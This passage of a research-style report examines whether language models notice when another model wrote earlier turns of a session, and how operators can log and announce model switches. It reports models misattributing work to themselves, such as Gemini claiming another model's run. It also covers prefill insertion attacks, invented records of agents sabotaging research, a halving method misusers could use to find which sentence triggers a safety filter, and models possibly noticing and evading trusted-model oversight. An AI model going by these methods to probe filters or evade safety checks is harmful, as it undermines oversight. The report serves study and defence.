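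These experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the current frontier. G. and Lindsey did not test agent sessions, where a model's own text alternates with files and tool results.

### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

To the later model, everything the earlier one wrote is a prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured how well models can tell such text from their own in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Their main benchmark has 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that favoured the other option, let the model continue and asked whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me"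 without reasoning first.

They inserted text in three places. The table gives Opus 4.5's detection rates, the rates when the writer of the inserted text had five of Opus's real answers to imitate, and the cue Opus cited most often when explaining a detection.

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected after imitation | Most common cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the model's reasoning | 34% | 6% | Unusual structure (97% of explanations) |
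| The first 25 words or so of its answer | 35% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (77%) |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (69%) |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an answer that was its own. But a swap leaves complete earlier answers in the session, and those were the hardest to detect.

The 9% to 35% range understates how often Opus might detect another model's text after a swap, because Opus wrote the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for the option it normally rejects. When another model reworded that text but kept the argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a 10% detection rate to 34%. The rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

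Whether a model detects inserted text depends as much on how it is asked as on the text itself. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning. This is weaker evidence about real swaps because Wang and colleagues could not write into Claude's real, hidden reasoning, so they put the text in the visible answer after a tag that opens a reasoning passage. Almost every explanation of a detection mentioned that tag, and a real swap would not normally leave one.

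Letting Opus reason first or telling it what signs to look for raised its balanced accuracy on complete earlier answers to between 69% and 72%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text and the share of its own text that the model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. If Opus still recognised all of its own answers, 70% would mean that it caught four in ten of the inserted ones.

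### Detecting the text and abandoning its position

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice. For Opus 4.5, inserted text that argued for the wrong option multiplied the odds of a return by 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7, compared with text that argued for the right one. Rewording by another model had a large effect on detection but hardly any on the return.

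This is probably because the two tasks need different information. To judge who wrote an argument for blockbusters, a model has to go by the wording, since it could have argued for either side. It can choose between blockbusters and indie games without judging authorship, because the question is still in the history and a stable preference will tend to produce the same answer again. Another of their results fits this explanation. The more consistently Opus had chosen an option before the test, the more often it returned to that option, but its detection rate stayed flat.

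A reversal is therefore poor evidence that the later model noticed a change of author. With complete earlier answers, Opus went back to its own choice without flagging the text in 28% of cases, and flagged the text but kept the inserted choice in 4%. Overall, it kept the inserted choice in about two thirds of cases. If the assistant in the theatre session recommends one ticketing plan in turn 3 and the opposite in turn 6, the reversal is evidence about the preferences behind the two answers, but doesn't show whether the substitute recognised that it had not written turn 3.

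### Records of ordinary agent work

Preference questions are very unlike a working session, so Wang and colleagues had six models produce coding runs, other agent runs and everyday chats, then asked models whether they had written the assistant's side of each record. A model that has just taken over a session is in a similar position. They used four versions of the question, and the table shows balanced accuracy on the coding runs.

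| Model asked | Mentions possible insertion | Doesn't mention it | Mentions it and asks for reasoning | Explains prefilling and lists signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |

No model does well in every condition, and the same wording can raise one Claude model's accuracy and lower another's. Accuracy also depends on the type of record. With the first wording, GPT-5.2 scored 74% on chats and Opus 4.5 scored 52%. An auditor who took a model and a question from this table and used them on a different kind of session would have little idea how accurate the answers were.

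The table also leaves out swaps between Claude models, which auditors may most want to catch. When Wang and colleagues tested a Claude model, they excluded records by other Claude models, so the results don't show whether Haiku, for example, can tell that it has inherited a session from Sonnet.

Several things besides authorship influenced the answers:

- **Hidden tags.** Inspect, the evaluation software, added encoded tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved records. People looking at the transcript couldn't see them, but the models could. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to disown the text. Removing them shifted its rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points the other way on coding runs.
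- **Success.** Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding runs that had solved the problem. Gemini claimed one successful run by Sonnet 4.5 with the words "I remember the whole thinking process."
- **A general tendency to disown.** Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. A model that always answers this way detects every swap and also flags every honest session, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Opus 4.6's 54% with the first wording is close to that, though its 86% with the most detailed wording suggests that the tendency depends heavily on the question.

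Records of misconduct pose a similar problem. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of a set of invented records in which an agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. That rate doesn't establish recognition, because there were no genuine Opus records of such behaviour for comparison, and nobody knows how many records like these it would have disowned if it had written them.

The tags are a flaw in an experiment, but a real swap can leave similar marks, such as another company's tool-call identifiers. A model that notices these marks has found real evidence. But the auditor can also find them with a text search, whose result doesn't depend on how someone phrased a question.

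The preference for successful work is part of a wider pattern. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. The models tended to claim whatever text they judged to be better. Their accuracy was good against weaker authors, whose text they rejected, but below chance against stronger authors, whose text they claimed. When models chose between two texts, their answers to "Which did you write?" and "Which is better?" were highly correlated.

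This would make recognition depend on the direction of a swap. The later model should tend to claim work it inherits from a stronger model and disown work it inherits from a weaker one. A swap to a weaker model, which is what a dishonest reseller would make, would then be the one the later model is least likely to report. St. Amand and colleagues didn't test swapped sessions, so this is only a prediction from their results.

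They also found that recognition was weaker when the text stood in the model's own turns than when a user presented it for judgment. The condition closest to an inherited answer was a single text in the model's own turn. In that condition, every model's accuracy at telling its own writing from that of an equally strong author was within five percentage points of chance.

Finished code may give a later model even less to recognise. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether five commercial models, including GPT-5, could pick out their own Python solutions, and compared them with simple rules such as "choose the longer solution". The results were largely negative. Some Claude models did better on full runs, perhaps because a coding agent's record contains more than finished code.

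### Remarks that nobody asked for

Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same set of conversations, in which one of the assistant's turns was either left alone or replaced, usually with a turn from another model. They asked each model how likely it was that this turn came from a different source than the assistant's other turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced and one original turn, it would rate the replaced one higher about 80% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than chance.

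In this test, the models could compare the suspect turn with the assistant's other turns, much as an auditor does. The setup resembles a session in which another model answers one message and the first then returns, except that the model being asked had usually written none of the text. The replacement sometimes differed starkly from the other turns. In one conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, the assistant's own turns were short and casual, and the replacement was a formal list of resources by GPT-4o-mini.

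A later model can notice that a turn is odd more easily than it can identify the odd part. When asked to point to the inserted sentences, Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right ones. In the Richmond conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one of the 13 inserted sentences.

The researchers then gave the models the same conversations with only a request to continue helping. Fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and the rate was no higher when a turn had been replaced. Sonnet 4, for example, had put the chance of an insertion in the Richmond conversation at 85% when asked directly, and had described the dramatic shift in style. When it was only asked to continue, it didn't mention the shift and wrote its answer in the formal style of the inserted list.

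That is the same imitation that Tian measured after model swaps. Here the model had enough information to identify the foreign turn, but the request didn't require it to. So if a later model doesn't mention a swap, that is almost no evidence that none took place.

Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 made unprompted remarks in these conversations. Wang and colleagues print one example, which they describe as cherry-picked. In the inserted turn, the assistant boasts about identity theft and other fraud, and Opus 4.5 replies that it would not say these things. In an ordinary swap, the later model inherits nothing this outrageous to object to.

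Even when inserted text is objectionable, a model usually doesn't remark that someone else wrote it. In a further test, Wang and colleagues inserted answers to moral and safety-related questions that Opus 4.5 would normally reject. Opus went back on the inserted reasoning in 87% of cases, compared with 49% for the harmless choices. But in the 493 continuations where it reversed an inserted position, it essentially never attributed the text to someone else. It treated the question as a leading one or the earlier answer as its own mistake.

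### From a break in style to a reason for it

If the substitute in the theatre session does notice that turns 1 to 4 don't read like its own work, it might conclude that someone brought it in to correct the earlier model. To get there, it would have to infer first that the break in style means another author wrote those turns, and then that the change of author was meant as a correction.

A model's own text may look foreign to it, so text that looks foreign may not come from another model. Llama judged that text it had written in a pirate persona was not its own, and Opus 4.6 did the same with most of its own successful coding runs. A changed system prompt or a compacted history can also cause a break in the session when the model hasn't changed. When Wang and colleagues told Opus 4.5 beforehand that some of its turns might not be its own, it detected more insertions. But in the test with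 complete earlier answers, it also reversed untouched answers in 12% of cases, up from 1% without the warning.

Even if the first inference is right, the model may have been changed for an ordinary reason, such as safety routing, overload or cost. A developer may also have written the earlier turns by hand as examples. Deliberate correction does happen, but it is only one of many possibilities. In one safety method that St. Amand and colleagues mention, a trusted model edits the output of a model that its operators don't trust.

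The text usually doesn't show why the model was switched, because the reason isn't part of the later model's input. One operator might replace the model after turn 4 to save money, and another because the first model made mistakes. If the history, the new message and the substitute are the same, the substitute receives exactly the same input in both cases. Neither the substitute nor a later reader can do better than guess from how common each reason is.

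A noticeable break is weak evidence of a deliberate correction. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, if half of all such breaks involve another author and one change of author in 20 is a deliberate correction, a break has a 2.5% chance of marking a correction. The share of author changes that are corrections would have to be very high before correction became the best explanation.

Better evidence has to differ depending on the reason. A fallback marker points to safety routing, and a switch right after a cybersecurity request makes routing more likely even without a marker. A new instruction to review the earlier work would point to correction. An edited answer might no longer agree with the tool results beside it, which a change of model alone wouldn't cause.

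None of these studies measures whether models make the second inference. Wang and colleagues asked models to classify the likely source of a replaced turn, and Opus 4.6 was right 87% of the time. The choices were the same source, another dataset, another model, a human editor or unsure, which cover where the text came from but not why it was there. Several of their other questions mentioned a "prefill attack", so a model that gave this explanation may have been repeating it rather than inferring it.

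A suitable experiment would switch models for several known reasons, include sessions without a switch, and ask the model an open question about what had happened. The evidence in the record would also have to differ between reasons, because with identical input the model could only answer correctly by luck or by guessing from the base rate.

### Will later models read swaps reliably?

The best evidence that a later model can recognise another model's writing comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They asked models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither model had samples to compare or a list of candidates.

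Results were very different about a year earlier, when *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models a list of all ten and asked which had written a text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would have given 10%. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, GPT-5 and several others almost always said no, while GLM said yes for nearly half of the texts.

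Newer models probably account for much of the improvement, although the two studies also asked different questions. Bai and colleagues required models to name the exact model, while the 98% is for naming the company. A model that can recognise Anthropic's style may still be unable to tell Sonnet from Haiku. Outside the three large companies, accuracy in the newer study was at most 35%. The models usually attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude and those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT, so some of the old bias remains.

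The later model should find the earlier answers easier to judge because they are in the earlier model's ordinary style; imitation blurs only the answers written after the switch. If the original model returns, it has a harder task, because the substitute's answers already resemble its own. However, Desai and colleagues tested recognition on separate texts presented for judgment, and recognition was weaker in other studies when the text appeared in the model's own turns.

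The evidence from ordinary sessions better supports the opposing view, that later models mostly adopt what they inherit. Models continued replaced conversations without comment, and Opus 4.5 usually kept an inserted choice. Choi and colleagues found that later models adopted much of the earlier model's way of searching. These results don't contradict the 98% figure, since a model that can identify a text can still imitate it.

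For now, it seems reasonable to expect a later model to carry on in the inherited style unless someone asks about it, and to expect newer models to answer that question better than Opus 4.5 did. Training could improve them further. St. Amand and colleagues trained three open models to recognise their own text in one kind of test, which generally improved their accuracy in other kinds. It is unknown how well a late-2026 model would do with a session it had really inherited, especially if the earlier model came from the same family.

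An auditor who asks anyway should also ask the same question about sessions that the model certainly wrote. Suppose one session in ten contains a swap. If the model answers "not me" for 9% of inherited sessions and 1% of its own, that answer raises the chance of a swap from 10% to 50%, while "me" lowers it only to 9%. If the model is right about 80% of both kinds, the chance is 31% after "not me" and 3% after "me". If it answers "not me" every time, as Opus 4.6 came close to doing, the chance stays at 10%.

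## Recording and announcing a switch

The operator of a service knows about a model swap when it happens, so it can spare an auditor most of the work described so far by recording it. When the service moves the theatre manager's session to a cheaper model after turn 4, one line in a log is enough. The operator also has to decide whether to tell the user and the later model, and whether to let the user refuse the switch.

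### Logging the model behind every call

Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging the model that wrote each turn. For agents, the log needs an entry for every model call, because one turn can include several. Anthropic warns developers that a single turn can produce several refusals, for example from an agent and from the subagents working on parts of its task. The fallback setting on the main request also doesn't carry over to calls made inside tools, so two calls in the same turn may follow different rules.

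Two models can work on the same call. If the answer is streamed, a fallback model can finish what the first model started. Without streaming, the fallback model starts again without the partial text, which the response also omits. In both cases the usage list covers both attempts, so the log should keep the whole list.

An entry for the theatre session might look like this:

```json
{"session": "tickets", "turn": 5, "call": 1,
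 "requested_model": "claimed-model",
 "answering_model": "substitute",
 "reason": "cost",
 "history": "full"}
```

The last field shows whether the later model received the full history or a summary. OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a similar record. The code change *Feat: add model reroute notification (#12001)* added an event with the old model, the new model, the reason for the switch, and identifiers for the conversation and turn. At first, the only listed reason was high-risk cyber activity, but the developers wanted the format to cover others, such as capacity planning.

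Such a log takes little space and doesn't have to contain the conversation. While Anthropic keeps a session on its fallback model, which lasts about an hour, it stores that model's name and a hash of the conversation, a short code computed from the text. If an operator kept similar entries for longer, an auditor with a transcript could check which model wrote it.

The log should be separate from the history that goes back to the model. When a model declines a request, Anthropic tells developers to remove that model's reasoning and unfinished tool calls from the next request, so the history alone is an incomplete record. Log data can also leak into the history. Wang and colleagues traced the hidden tags in their experiment to message identifiers from an internal field. The evaluation software added these identifiers to the assistant's text when a connection accepted only plain text.

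### A notice at the message concerned

A log can confirm a switch only for people who can read it, so everyone else needs a notice beside the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users will see a notice and a label. The model menu also stays on the weaker model, so a user who misses the notice may still see the change there.

Users can miss a notice that the model has changed. In *Model switches mid-conversation*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that the model they chose didn't stay selected. According to a reply, Cursor can change a chat's model when the user reaches a usage limit, and it shows a notice, "but it's easy to miss". The user answered that they hadn't reached a limit, so this may not have been the cause.

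A company can also start switching models before all its programs notify users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 while only a test version of one Codex program displayed a message about the switch. OpenAI expected the other programs to display one within days. Until then, their users saw no notice, but they could find which model had answered in the API request logs.

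The main drawback of announcing a switch is that it interrupts users, some more than others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the safeguards intentionally broad and warns people who do cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. A security engineer could therefore see many notices in a day, most of them about legitimate work, and stop reading them. Users can also read a notice as an accusation. OpenAI includes a note in its safety messages that they don't by themselves mean it has found a violation.

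### Telling the later model

Codex also notifies the later model of a switch. *fix(core,app-server) resume with different model (#10719)* (Hurd, 2026) made Codex add a message with the new model's instructions when a user resumes a session on a different model. In later versions of the code, this message starts with the tag "model_switch". The message mostly describes how the new model should work, so the tag is the main sign to the model that a switch occurred.

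If the new model accepts less text than the old one, Codex first compacts the session by having the old model summarize it. *Handle model-switch base instructions after compaction (#11659)* removes the switch message from that request and restores it for the new model, so the old model writes its summary without any notice in its input that another model will take over. A later change, *core: bundle settings diff updates into one dev/user envelope (#12417)*, rebuilds the message and places it before the other instructions. An older switch message can still be lost, because Codex may rebuild a compacted history from the user's messages and a summary. This is another reason to keep the authorship log elsewhere.

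Telling the later model about the switch removes its doubt about who wrote the earlier turns, but may not improve its work. Khraishi and colleagues suggest a short handoff instruction but didn't test one. In Ganz and colleagues' coding experiment, telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. A warning can also do harm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it made Opus 4.5 reverse more of its own untouched answers.

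*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) offers a possible reason why a note has so little effect. The paper studies models that judge an action more favourably when it appears to be their own, and mainly hypothesises that the action's position in the conversation matters more than an explicit statement of who wrote it. After a swap, the earlier model's work is still in the assistant's turns, whatever the note says. A developer who wants the later model to check that work could instead present it in a user's message, which is the study's neutral condition.

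A more specific note might help more. In the theatre session, the operator could use the note to tell the substitute that another model wrote turns 1 to 4 and ask it to check the refund method against the ticket file. Cursor tests versions of its harness side by side on real users and tracks how much of the agent's proposed code those users keep. An operator could compare handoff notes in the same way.

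### Letting the user stop instead

When a message is flagged, Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model by default. A user who has turned this setting off can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. The API stops by default instead of switching models.

When a request to GPT-5.6 in Codex needs additional safety checks, OpenAI lets the user choose whether to wait for them or retry with the faster and less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only this control, so it doesn't rule out silent switches for other reasons.

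Letting users refuse a switch removes the doubt about consent, and it matters most when a wrong answer is worse than none. But refusing a switch stops the work, so an agent left running overnight may pause at its second step and still be there in the morning. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critical essay about the two models, agrees with Anthropic that an announced fallback is a far better experience than a refusal. That is a fair argument for making fallback the default, but it doesn't justify removing the setting that lets users refuse it.

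The safety check can trigger again if the flagged request is still in the history when the user returns to the original model. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message.

### Replaying old sessions before allowing a switch

Some switches shouldn't happen at all, because the later model does badly with the earlier one's history. Khraishi and colleagues propose a "handoff regression" to find them in advance. An operator would run it like this:

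1. Collect stored sessions that model A handled, and cut each one just before an answer.
2. Give the history to candidate model B and score its answer.
3. Score B's answer to the same message after a history B wrote itself.
4. Average the differences, and block or investigate the switch if B does much worse after A.

A switch between two models needs a separate test in each direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 7.6 points on an instruction-following benchmark when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano gained 9.6 when it took over from Haiku. Nine models make 72 ordered pairs, but a formula that splits the effect into the earlier model's influence and the later model's susceptibility needs only 17 independent numbers. An operator can therefore use the formula for routine monitoring and save the full test for pairs it predicts badly.

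The number of sessions matters. Suppose an operator replays 200, and B fails 25 that it would have passed with its own history but passes 15 that it would have failed. The average difference Δ is −5 points, and the results differ in a share d of 20% of sessions. The standard error is

√((d − Δ²) / n) = √((0.20 − 0.0025) / 200) = 3.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +1, so the decline could be due to chance. With 1,000 sessions and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −8 to −2.

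A good result can also mislead, because the test compares B only with itself. On the reading questions, GPT-5-nano scored slightly higher when continuing Claude Sonnet 4.5's history than when continuing its own, but far lower than Sonnet. The operator should therefore also score A's own continuation.

Real sessions are harder to replay than benchmarks. The stored user messages respond to A's answers and may make no sense after B's. There is often no automatic score, and an agent needs its files restored to their earlier state. Monitoring the first turns after a real switch, which Khraishi and colleagues also advise, could catch some of the problems a replay misses.

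The test should cover refusals as well as ability. The blog post *The Provider Failover That Swapped Your Safety Policy Mid-Conversation* describes a user who gets twelve careful answers about prescribing a controlled drug, then a flat refusal because an outage moved the session to another company's model. The post recommends testing each model's refusals and tone with a fixed set of questions before letting it take over. It also recommends keeping a session with one provider where possible. The story is an illustration, and the post doesn't measure how often this happens.

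### The case for silence

People who favour silent safety switches argue that a notice tells someone seeking dangerous instructions which request the filter caught, so they can reword it. If one sentence out of 16 triggers the filter and a notice follows each attempt, the misuser can test half the sentences, then half of the remaining ones, and find it in four attempts. With a silent switch, the misuser doesn't get this feedback and may waste time on the weaker model's work.

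Anthropic treats probing as a real problem but responds to it differently. Its API names the category that triggered a refusal, and the company charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where Anthropic says it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals before any output are free. The policy is evidence that Anthropic expects probing, but it doesn't show how much notices help misusers or how well the charge deters them.

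The other argument is that a message about a safety system, in the middle of a conversation about suicidal thoughts, might feel like a rejection. Because ChatGPT's router chose a model for each message, such notices could also appear and disappear several times in one conversation. A small label with the model's name would be less intrusive than an explanation. The concern is plausible but needs testing with users, and hiding the switch also has drawbacks. The Decoder reported that some users found the hidden routing patronizing and thought it blurred the line between child safety and general restrictions. These users had discovered the routing and objected to it, so their complaints don't show how distressed users in general would react to a notice.

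### The case for disclosure

The argument from research is stronger. In its report on the hidden measure in Fable 5, WinBuzzer (2026) wrote that researchers and developers need to be able to distinguish a direct answer from one shaped by a safeguard. Suppose the claimed model would score 80% on a test and the substitute 60%. If the service reroutes 5% of the questions, the measured score is 79%, and few people would notice. If it reroutes half the questions on a cybersecurity test, the measured score is 70%, ten points away from either model's score. The evaluators who struggled to test Fable 5 had this problem too, but they knew about it because the reroutes were announced.

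Publishing a general policy, as Anthropic did in its system card, isn't enough, because a researcher still can't tell which answers the measure affected.

A customer who pays for one model and gets another has paid the wrong price. If the provider bills each answer at the rates of the model that wrote it, as Anthropic does, the customer can check the model label on each answer against the bill.

Disclosure also matters when an agent acts on inherited work, because the later model may keep the earlier one's misreadings. The person responsible for the agent can order a review after a switch only if they know it happened. There is good evidence that later models inherit errors, but little evidence that telling them about the switch corrects those errors, so telling the person is probably more useful.

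Announcing a switch doesn't make the restriction behind it acceptable. Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision to announce the Fable 5 switches but would have preferred the company to stop refusing such requests altogether.

### When the switch is a safety measure

A safety switch can be hard to keep silent. Users discovered ChatGPT's router through a model name in the technical data, and even if an operator hides the name, the model's writing and habits can still reveal the switch. But the text is weaker evidence of a safety switch than of a swap by a dishonest relay. LINEUP, Tian's comparison test, sends the same history to the claimed model through the provider's official service. If the provider's own safety check caused the switch, it would probably reroute those requests too, and the suspect answer would look normal beside other answers from the substitute. A user would have to compare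 it with harmless sessions on other subjects, which makes false alarms more likely.

The later model may also be able to recognise the switch. This matters when an operator who distrusts a model has another one take over for a few turns, because the first model then returns to a history containing answers it didn't write. In tests by Wang and colleagues, some models could rate such text as foreign but almost never mentioned it unasked, so a model that doesn't mention the switch may still have noticed it. These studies didn't test whether a model would change its behaviour because of what it recognised.

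Announcing the switch in the conversation removes that uncertainty in an unwelcome way, because any model that reads the history can then see that a safety measure took place, where it began and perhaps what triggered it. This follows from how a session works, but finding out how the announcement affects the model's behaviour takes an experiment. The small change that Ganz and colleagues saw in Opus came from ordinary coding tasks, so it gives little guidance about a model that has a reason to avoid the safety check.

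To tell the user about a switch without telling the model directly, an operator can show a notice on the user's screen, write the details to the log, and leave both out of the conversation history. This protects the user's right to know, but the model can still learn of the switch if the user mentions it, for example by asking "Why did the model change?" in the next message.
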